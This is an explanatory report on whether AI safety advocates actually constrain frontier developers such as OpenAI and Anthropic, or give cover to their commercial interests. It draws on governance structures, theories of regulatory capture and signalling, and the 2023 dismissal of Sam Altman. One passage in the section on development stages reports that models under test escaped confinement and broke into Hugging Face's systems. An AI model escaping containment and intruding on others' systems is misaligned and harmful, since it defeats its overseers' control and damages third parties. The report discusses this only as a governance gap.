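# Do AI safety advocates constrain AI developers, or give cover to their competitive interests?

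## Who the safety advocates are and what is in dispute

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen or the loss of human control over powerful systems. Much of this work happens inside or close to the companies that build the technology. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable general models. A safety advocate is anyone who presses these developers to reduce severe risks. The term covers people in very different positions, including researchers who test models for dangerous skills, chief executives who warn of catastrophe while their companies sell AI subscriptions, and protesters outside those companies' offices.

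People disagree about what this advocacy achieves. Some credit it with delayed models, lost contracts and new laws. Others think that advocates have little say over what gets built, or that companies use the warnings to sell products, shape regulation and slow their rivals. In this report, a constraint is a change in what a developer trains, releases or spends that it would not have made for commercial reasons alone. A delay forced by a chip shortage is therefore not a constraint, even if safety advocates welcome it. Cover is safety language whose main effect is to advance the speaker's commercial interest, whether or not the speaker is sincere.

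### Where a decision can change

A frontier model's training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which it learns from vast amounts of data. The developer decides how big the run will be and when it starts, so anyone who wants to slow the growth of AI capabilities, rather than make a finished model safer, has to influence the developer at this stage or during later training. Much of that later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, though OpenAI called this an aspiration.

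Next, the developer's own staff use the model for code and research. The developer then decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with which filters against misuse. When selling it, the developer also chooses its customers and the uses a contract permits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, groups the company's safeguards into similar stages, with containment during research, close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse once outsiders have access.

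The stage matters because a veto over release can't prevent harm that happens before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their confinement and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points to a gap in how the company's written rules cover unreleased models. OpenAI's older safety framework (a developer's published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and how it will handle them) applies to models in internal use. The newer one, written to comply with Californian and European law, largely covers models that outsiders can use.

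### The advocates and their powers

Safety staff test models, design safeguards and write up the evidence that others use to make decisions. They have little formal authority. OpenAI's older framework makes a Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards suffice, but the group can only advise. Staff have more informal power, because they are hard to replace and can quit and speak publicly. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity, according to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up millions of dollars in equity. Such resignations are good evidence of sincerity, but a person can resign only once, and afterwards no longer sees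 what the company is doing. Staff can also act politically while they stay. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI employees' political donations aligned with the side favoured by Anthropic, a direct competitor.

Directors and executives have the power to stop what a company is doing. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, though he returned within days. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured terms meant to preserve the nonprofit's control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists them. Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only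 the mission (to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity) and not stockholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards, and can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

That is a strong formal power, and the committee has used it at least a little. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. The public does not know which models were delayed, for how long, or why, so it is hard to say whether the delays hurt OpenAI. Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job. The committee's members are part-time, the campaign found no public evidence of staff dedicated to oversight, and as of September 2026 every member of the nonprofit's board except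 Kolter also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee.

Anthropic has a different arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes it as an independent body of five trustees, insulated from any financial interest in the company, who can elect and remove some of the company's directors. Sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), works out from the company's charter that the trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats in early October 2026. But one of the four was vacant, so the trust's appointees held three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. The agreement that governs the trust is not public.

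Anthropic then sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, under terms that gave its founders most of the remaining power. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reported from the prospectus that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and six co-founders together hold 50.1% of the voting power. Outside shareholders therefore cannot outvote them. These seven run the company, and several are among the best-known people warning about AI. If Anthropic's leaders fail to act on their own warnings, the explanation would have to be competition, the need for capital, or their own judgement of what is safe, rather than a shareholder vote.

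Independent evaluators test models and safeguards from outside the developer's chain of command. Some are now embedded, working inside a developer with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations in its pilot, and sets protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Evaluators can investigate and publish, but the company still decides what to do and largely decides whom to let in. OpenAI's older framework commits it to working with third parties, while the newer one provides only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

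Campaigners have no authority inside a company, so they try to influence people who do. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organises public statements. PauseAI and similar groups want development to stop or slow, and protest is one of their methods. Others lobby legislators or go to court. Officials can be much stronger allies than public opinion. Delaware's attorney general could bargain with OpenAI because state law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are everyone. Funders decide which advocacy groups and evaluators can exist. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, is funded by a $36 million grant from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

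### Why the groups overlap

In AI, unlike most industries, the campaigners and the companies often come from the same small circle. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind, which Google later bought. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission of safe development. In 2021 seven of its employees left to found Anthropic, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a technology. Some former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that personal conflict between Amodei and Altman also played a part. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, many of them through effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers. Anthropic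 now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep that culture.

People have also moved from AI developers to outside safety work. Paul Christiano, who worked on safety with Amodei at OpenAI, left in 2021 to start a research nonprofit. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Coxon addressed more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company's shares began trading.

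Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many newly rich employees may also become large donors, although most of their shares are locked up until spring 2027. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety rather than global health or animal welfare. Still, Stan reported that the next wave of safety funding was waiting on the stock-market listings of AI companies, so some groups that scrutinise these companies may come to depend on wealth from them. This is a conflict of interest, but so far it has not stopped public criticism. The Center for AI Safety timed its harshest public attack on Anthropic for the day before a listing that would enrich many of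 the most likely donors to AI safety.

### The two claims

Critics of safety advocacy tend to conflate two claims. The weakness claim is that safety advocates have too little leverage to change what frontier developers train, release or spend, and that companies sideline them when safety and profit conflict. The cover claim is that the main effect of the industry's safety language is to serve the competitive interests of the companies that use it.

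The claim that safety advocates are too weak to constrain developers often rests on an argument about capital. Only big investors and technology companies can fund frontier training, and they expect a return. According to this argument, a developer that gives up profit for safety will lose its funding and chips to one that does not, so safety teams and unusual charters last only until they become expensive. The argument is plausible, but its strict form rules out any constraint that reduces profit. Even a few clear examples of such constraints would leave its defenders with a weaker claim, such as that constraints are rare or small.

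Alexander lists three versions of the claim that safety advocates give cover to AI developers' interests, then argues against them. One is that talk of danger is advertising, because a system clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough for office work. Another is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular version involves regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates. The argument is that if only a few well-connected companies can be trusted with a dangerous product, the law will shut out everyone else.

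Whether safety advocates constrain developers and whether they give them cover are separate questions. A protester whom every company ignores does neither. A company may believe its own warnings and still win customers by them. A safety team that never alters a launch but features in the sales pitch provides cover without constraint. An executive who holds back a model at real expense and then benefits from the good publicity does both, so neither description alone is enough.

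Critics can claim that safety advocacy gives cover to a company's competitive interests without claiming that advocates are powerless. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture investor who became the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups, which implies that advocates have influence.

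### Who holds them

The broadest support for the claim that safety advocacy gives cover to developers' competitive interests is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised in November 2026. Its signatories say Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it weakens its safety pledges and lobbies for rules that suit it. They include AI ethicists such as Rumman Chowdhury and Émile Torres, and the investor Joseph Jacks. Executives of other AI companies also signed, among them Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. So did Guillaume Verdon, founder of a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and the founder of PauseAI. Some signatories would gain if Anthropic's reputation fell, but most of the professors and novelists would not. Critics outside the coalition have made similar accusations. Bloomberg's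 *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes a long-standing accusation of "doom marketing", and the technology critic Brian Merchant, in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026), accused Anthropic of trying to write its own laws.

The statement stands out for the number of safety campaigners who signed it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute think the danger is real and that Anthropic exploits it. They also lean towards the weakness claim, at least about advocates inside AI companies. The center charges, among other things, that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Adler told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".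 People in this camp do not treat evidence against Anthropic as evidence against safety advocacy.

The companies reject both claims. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought "a race to the top on safety", in which developers compete to be careful. When Sacks made his accusation, Amodei published a rebuttal, and the investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", though Fortune (2025) noted that Hoffman's firm had invested in it.

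Alexander has a better case against the cover claim than either of them. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. He also cites a 62-page debate about AI risk in which Amodei took part in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is nearly decisive evidence against the idea that the companies invented the danger to lift their share prices. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that sincere warnings now benefit a company, because a belief held in 2013 can become profitable in 2026.

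Others find the record mixed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely, greatly appreciates some of Anthropic's actions, including some that required substantial sacrifice, but finds others "deeply disappointing". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he argues that the verdict depends partly on how hard one thinks the safety problem is. If operational excellence and real concern for safety would be enough to solve it, Anthropic looks good, though it has some operations to fix. If the problem is much harder than that, he thinks things look grim for every developer, including Anthropic.

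## How safety claims can serve a company, and how advocates can restrain one

People who say that safety talk gives cover to AI companies have at least four mechanisms in mind. Warnings might advertise a product, win rules that hurt rivals, head off rules altogether, or justify building the dangerous technology first. Each mechanism would lead a company to act differently, and two of them would lead it to act in opposite ways, so it matters which one a critic is alleging.

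### Danger as advertising

Warnings about a product also advertise its power. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, a blog post about Anthropic, Trent (2026) argued that catastrophe makes a better story than another 200 points on an internal test. In his account, Anthropic ships the most capable model it can, publishes a report on the dangers of capable models, and then asks for rules that only a handful of developers can afford to follow. Trent objects to how the company uses these dangers, though he doesn't think they are imaginary.

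If companies use danger as advertising, they should warn most loudly when they have something to sell, and sales should follow soon afterwards. The timing proves little by itself, because a more capable model is both more dangerous and more marketable, and an honest company would also warn people at launch. Whether the company holds the model back after the warning is better evidence, because a company that uses danger as advertising has no reason to give up revenue for long. This is why models that developers held back, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, matter so much to this argument.

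A company can also engage in safety-washing, which means presenting itself, its products or its policies as safer than its conduct warrants. The online post *Safetywashing* proposed the term by analogy with greenwashing. Its example of greenwashing was a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. The post adds that greenwashing often does some good. For example, hotel signs that discourage guests from having their towels washed probably save a little water. So a real safeguard can still be part of safety-washing if the company claims far more for it than it delivers.

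Safety-washing is harder to catch than greenwashing. A reader commenting on *Beware safety washing* pointed out that people can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to show objectively that a company's approach is wrong.

### Rules that raise rivals' costs

Economists developed the theory behind this accusation long before anyone made it about AI. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation and benefits from it. An industry that wins a cash subsidy has to share it with every new firm it attracts, so established firms prefer rules that keep newcomers out. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also found that Texas and Louisiana had once limited loads to 7,000 pounds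 for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, while trucks that served only one station could carry twice as much.

People now call this idea regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. An essay in ProMarket objects that "as a rule" is too strong. Stigler also described limits on what an industry can get. For example, small firms carry more weight in politics than in the market. When the US government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%.

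In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained how a dominant firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. The firm doesn't have to drive its rivals out of the market, or lose money first as it would in a price war. A mandatory product standard, they wrote, "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator". The firm profits if the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose a testing rule adds $1 to the leader's cost of serving a customer and $5 to a small rival's. The small rivals cut back, the market price rises by $2, and the leader earns $1 more on each customer. The strategy would fail if customers stopped buying when the price rose.

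Much of the cost of complying with AI rules, such as legal fees and audits, does not grow in proportion to sales, so a large developer can bear it more easily than a small one. A rule that exempts small developers spares startups this cost, though it could still hurt a large rival with fewer safety staff.

Such rules also need public support. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) offers an explanation of how they get it. While reviewing proposed regulations for the US government, Yandle had met industry representatives who were afraid he would get rid of costly rules. He compared them to bootleggers who support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for the same laws on moral grounds, and the bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, gain a day without legal competition. Neither group has to deceive the other, or even talk to it. In the AI version, safety campaigners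 are the Baptists and large developers are the bootleggers. But a chief executive who fears AI and whose company leads the market would be both, which makes motives much harder to judge than in Yandle's story.

If this mechanism is at work, leading companies should seek binding rules, especially those with high fixed costs, and resist rules that would burden them most. But showing that a rule favours large firms is not enough to show capture. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts the economist Sam Peltzman's point that rules can improve safety and reduce competition at the same time. American drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large companies can afford far more easily than small ones, yet few people conclude that the requirement is a fraud. A critic of AI regulation therefore needs to show that a company shaped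 a rule to its own advantage beyond what safety required.

### Self-regulation offered to avert law

Companies may instead adopt voluntary restraints so that legislators leave them alone. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this as a game about pollution. Firms first choose how much to clean up voluntarily, and consumers then decide whether to bear the cost of organising and lobbying for a law. The firms do best by cleaning up just enough that lobbying no longer seems worthwhile. If consumers find it too hard to organise, firms have no reason to clean up voluntarily. Firms may also give up on voluntary measures if organising is very easy, because only an expensive clean-up would keep consumers from lobbying.

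American data fitted the model. Between 1987 and 1992, releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40% although no law limited them, and releases were lower in states where the threat of regulation was greater, as measured by membership of conservation groups. In the model, under certain assumptions, self-restraint also leaves both firms and consumers better off than a lobbying fight would. So a company's restraint can be real even when its reasons are selfish, and the campaigners who made the threat of law believable deserve some of the credit.

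Later evidence is less reassuring. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. If AI works the same way, a weak pledge that all the leading developers sign could do more to prevent legislation than a strong one from a single company.

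Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that model evaluations and alignment techniques (methods of making a model behave as its developers intend) can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. One of their examples is Amodei's 2024 response to SB 1047, a proposed Californian safety law. He wrote that the immaturity of the science of evaluations "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge do not argue that the techniques fail. They distinguish washing, which exaggerates or conceals what a practice does, from pretext, which conceals the company's reason for adopting it. Proof that a safeguard works would rebut a charge of washing, but the company could still be concealing why it adopted the safeguard.

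If this account is right, we should expect companies to make promises when a law looks likely, oppose binding versions of those promises, and weaken them when the threat passes. We should expect a company trying to raise its rivals' costs to ask for binding rules instead, so the same conduct can't confirm both accusations. Critics could cite Amodei for either one. He urged California not to legislate too early, but two years later *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development.

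A critic could reply that Anthropic changed its strategy, or that it opposes laws that would bind it and supports laws that would bind others. Both claims are reasonable but need evidence about whom each law would have hurt. If a critic treats support for a law as regulatory capture and opposition to a law as evasion, the company has no way to show good faith.

A company could combine the two mechanisms by backing a weak federal law to displace stricter state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. Amodei proposes the opposite, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. This counts somewhat against the accusation, but a position in an essay commits a company to little until there is a real bill.

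### Safety as a reason to race

The remaining mechanism is the argument that if somebody is going to build dangerous AI anyway, it's better for careful people to build it first. This argument works mostly on a company's own staff. Engineers who would otherwise refuse to work on the technology can join with a clear conscience, and the company can count each advance in capability as an advance for safety. Trent sees this logic in Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its promise of a hard pause on the grounds that less careful developers would take the lead if it slowed down alone.

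The argument might be right, but a company can use it to excuse almost any decision to speed up, because there will nearly always be a less careful rival. If safety serves mainly as a justification for racing, the company will keep up with the frontier whatever its tests find, and set aside its commitments whenever a rival gets close. People who joined because of safety will end up making models more capable or easier to sell. The clearest evidence against this view would be a company that deliberately fell behind its rivals and stayed behind as their lead grew.

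### How advocates can restrain a company

Advocates can make an unsafe choice more damaging for a company, or they can prevent the company from making it. Staff mostly do the former, because they are costly to replace and a public resignation gives colleagues and potential recruits a reason to reconsider working there. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, reported that Steven Adler had left OpenAI and called the global race towards human-level AI a "very risky gamble". But a resignation constrains a company only if it changes a later decision, and resignations will make the company less cautious if it replaces the people who leave with people who worry less about safety.

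A board or committee with formal authority over releases can halt one even when that loses the company money. But its members usually rely on the company for information, and employees and investors can resist its decisions.

Law binds a company's rivals too, so the company doesn't lose business by being careful. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, an online essay (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), argues that without law, better safety research could do harm. Only cautious developers would adopt the new safeguards. They would slow down, investors would move to faster companies, and the most reckless developers would end up in front. The author admits that the weakest premise is perhaps that caution slows a developer, since a careless company might suffer failures that set it back further. The argument is still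 a good reason not to judge safety research only by whether the best company adopts it.

Published evidence, such as a test result or an incident report, gives directors, legislators and customers something specific to act on, though it doesn't force anyone to act. It covers some stages of development better than others. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, recommended requiring companies to disclose certain severe risks to the government, particularly risks from models they use internally, which might otherwise escape public scrutiny.

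Customers can restrain a company by taking their money elsewhere. CNAS wants governments to reward safe and secure AI through their purchasing, and wants clearer legal liability and an insurance market so that developers bear more of the cost of accidents. Private customers are less promising allies because they worry about problems like leaked data, which a developer can fix without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. Customers can also punish caution, as the US government did when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute over military contracts.

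### The race to the top

Amodei calls his theory of how one careful company can change an industry the "race to the top". He thinks Anthropic should show that responsible practices are possible, then use "market-like forces" to get its rivals to adopt them. Other developers can copy safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, good practices attract talented people whom rivals also want, and published risk analyses help the public oversee all developers.

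His most concrete example is hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When candidates accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He writes that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in X once a few candidates have said this. He has seen similar effects, less often, with customers and the media.

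This mechanism is plausible, and it would be a form of influence even if it also helped Anthropic recruit. But the evidence is thin. It is Amodei's own recollection, he gives no example of X, and interest in a practice doesn't show that anyone adopted it. Mowshowitz likes the dynamic but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite X whether or not they care about it, giving rivals a false impression of what recruits want. He still expects the effects to be good in most cases.

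The race to the top may also be slow. In *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a 2025 post, Steven Adler notes that Anthropic often cites its safety framework as an example of this race, yet Meta did not publish a framework until 17 months after Anthropic did. He argues that the race needs a legal minimum, and credits Anthropic with never having claimed, as far as he knows, that the race would be enough.

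A more basic objection is that the strategy requires Anthropic to build the technology it warns about. Amodei concedes that a leading company can pull others upwards with more force, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the trade, and says the company has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is inducing others to run two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better practices. He believes even the best practices anyone has reached are still badly inadequate, which would make this a bad trade. He also points to Amodei's concession that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, the case for staying at the frontier depends on how much extra influence leading brings, which nobody has measured.

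### When a delay reveals sincerity

Outsiders can't tell from a company's words alone whether it cares about safety, since an insincere company can say the same things. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) describes a trade-off. A company can easily send a signal that requires little change in its behaviour, but one that demands more may be incompatible with staying competitive.

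A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere company would lose too much by copying it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used a somewhat broader definition in a 2023 brief on AI, covering any statement or action that will make the sender lose something if it breaks its word. The brief describes four kinds. A public commitment ties a company's hands, because breaking it is embarrassing. A company incurs sunk costs, such as investment in testing facilities, at the start, and installment costs, such as continuing verification, later. It can recover reducible costs, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret, over time.

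An expensive signal is informative only if it is easier to send for those who have the quality it is meant to show. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) illustrates this with education. Employers can see an applicant's degree but not how productive the applicant is. In the paper's example, a productive applicant needs half as much money and effort combined to get the same education as an unproductive one. Employers can therefore set a standard that only productive applicants find worth meeting. If education took the same money and effort for everyone, all applicants would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from the degree.

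The same reasoning applies to a company that delays a model. Suppose each week of delay costs $10 million in lost sales, and outsiders reward a long enough delay with a better reputation, worth $60 million in recruits, customers and goodwill from officials. An insincere company cares only about these sums. A sincere company also cares about the harm that extra testing might prevent and would pay $6 million for each week of testing, so a week of delay effectively costs it only $4 million. Whether outsiders can tell the two companies apart depends on how long a delay they require.

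| Delay that outsiders require | Insincere company's net gain | Sincere company's net gain | Who delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | $20 million | $44 million | Both |
| 10 weeks | −$40 million | $20 million | Only the sincere company |
| 16 weeks | −$100 million | −$4 million | Neither |

With these numbers, a delay shows that a company is sincere if it lasts more than 6 weeks ($60 million divided by $10 million) and less than 15 ($60 million divided by $4 million). An insincere company would also find a shorter delay good business, and neither kind of company would accept a longer one.

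The range shifts with the company's circumstances. If the company is short of chips and couldn't have served many more customers, a week of delay might cost only $3 million in sales. An insincere company would then wait 10 weeks, giving up $30 million in sales to gain $60 million. Or suppose the company is about to sell shares, and a reputation for caution is worth $150 million. A 10-week delay at the original $10 million a week would then earn an insincere company a net $50 million. In both cases, the public can no longer tell from a 10-week delay whether a company is sincere.

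Spence's model assumes that the people sending signals enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. But AI developers make announcements repeatedly, so an insincere developer might accept a loss on one delay to gain trust that it can exploit later. A long record of costly choices is therefore better evidence of sincerity than a single dramatic one.

### Four questions for each case

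The first test of whether advocates constrained a developer is which of its decisions changed. A new safety team or published policy is not enough by itself. The second test is how much revenue, computing power, staff or competitive position the developer gave up. A change that required no sacrifice may still have made people safer, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do under pressure.

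Another question is whether commercial interest alone would have produced the same decision. Commercial interest here includes reputation, so the 4-week delay in the example would not count as a constraint even if a sincere company chose it. The last question is who caused the change. If a regulator forced it, the company's safety team deserves no credit, though campaigners who persuaded the regulator might. Mowshowitz observes that events sometimes force Anthropic's decisions in ways that are not obvious.

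Outsiders can usually see a company's release decision but little else. They rarely know when the company originally planned to release a model, so they can't tell how long a delay was, and they don't know what the company lost by waiting. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of when to release AI models, treats this loss as specific to each developer and release, and not directly observable, so it tests a range of possible values instead of measuring one.

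A company's long silence may mean only that a launch is coming, so it doesn't show that the company is being careful. *Real Option AI* (2025) describes a common pattern in which developers wait, issue small patches, wait again and then make a large change. In the paper's model, this pattern results from the cost of upgrades, how easily a company can reverse them, and the company's control over what it publishes. The model also predicts that developers will disclose fewer performance and safety results just before a major release.

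The cause of a company's decision is the hardest thing to establish, because the arguments that led to it usually stay inside the company and executives have a strong incentive to present a forced choice as a principled one. Dated internal documents and sworn testimony help, though testimony can leave large gaps, as Zico Kolter's did about the delays at OpenAI. Comparing the company with rivals that faced the same market and chip shortage, but less pressure from advocates, can fill some of those gaps.

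## OpenAI's board and its safety team, 2023 to 2024

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was returning, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. In May 2024 the company disbanded the team it had created to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Critics often cite the two events together as proof that safety advocates inside a developer lose when they obstruct it.

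### The board and its case against Altman

OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise capital, but left the nonprofit in control and capped what investors and employees could earn. OpenAI's published rules allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes in the subsidiary, and only directors without stakes could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The Fletcher School notes that Microsoft had no seat on the board, though it had put in more than $13 billion by 2024. *Non-profit motives*, an article from November 2023, says that the directors answered only to themselves and that a majority of them could add or remove members.

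The board had six directors. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) had co-founded the company. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. The three independents were not a majority, so they needed Sutskever's vote.

Much of what is known about Sutskever's role comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder, who now runs the rival developer xAI. Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The case still produced sworn accounts from most of the people involved. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, recorded in October 2025, Sutskever said he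 had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, and a series of departures brought that about.

The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. He began it by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email and did not tell Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

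### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman would leave because he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The directors mentioned the mission but did not cite a dangerous model or a disputed release. They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman quit in protest.

Murati spent her two days in charge trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour either, and called the dismissal "amateur city".

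On Monday Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman. By that evening 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees" (South China Morning Post, *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*). A reporter for Fortune (2023) understood that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft the letter.

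Sutskever signed the letter himself and later testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. The other three directors held out until Tuesday, when they agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

During those days the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter. According to the Marketing AI Institute, she replied that she had not arranged the call with Anthropic and that he misremembered the other directors as supportive. The talks offer only limited support for the view that safety concerns serve competitors, because they were very brief and Sutskever dated the proposal to the weekend after the dismissal. He had heard only speculation about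 any other approach from Anthropic that month.

### Candour and safety

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the board's decision to remove Altman, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. She described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Her account differs from the popular one, in which directors worried about safety tried to stop a reckless company. The law firm WilmerHale later interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, it found that the decision came from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale was working for a committee of the new board, which is a reason for some caution, but its finding fits Toner's testimony.

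Safety still played a part, because some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety reviews. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department thought a new model could skip the company's deployment safety board, as Peters reported in *OpenAI's former CTO Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman lied*. Sutskever's memo made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model. But he had heard it from Murati, and he admitted under oath that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the board's other red flags.

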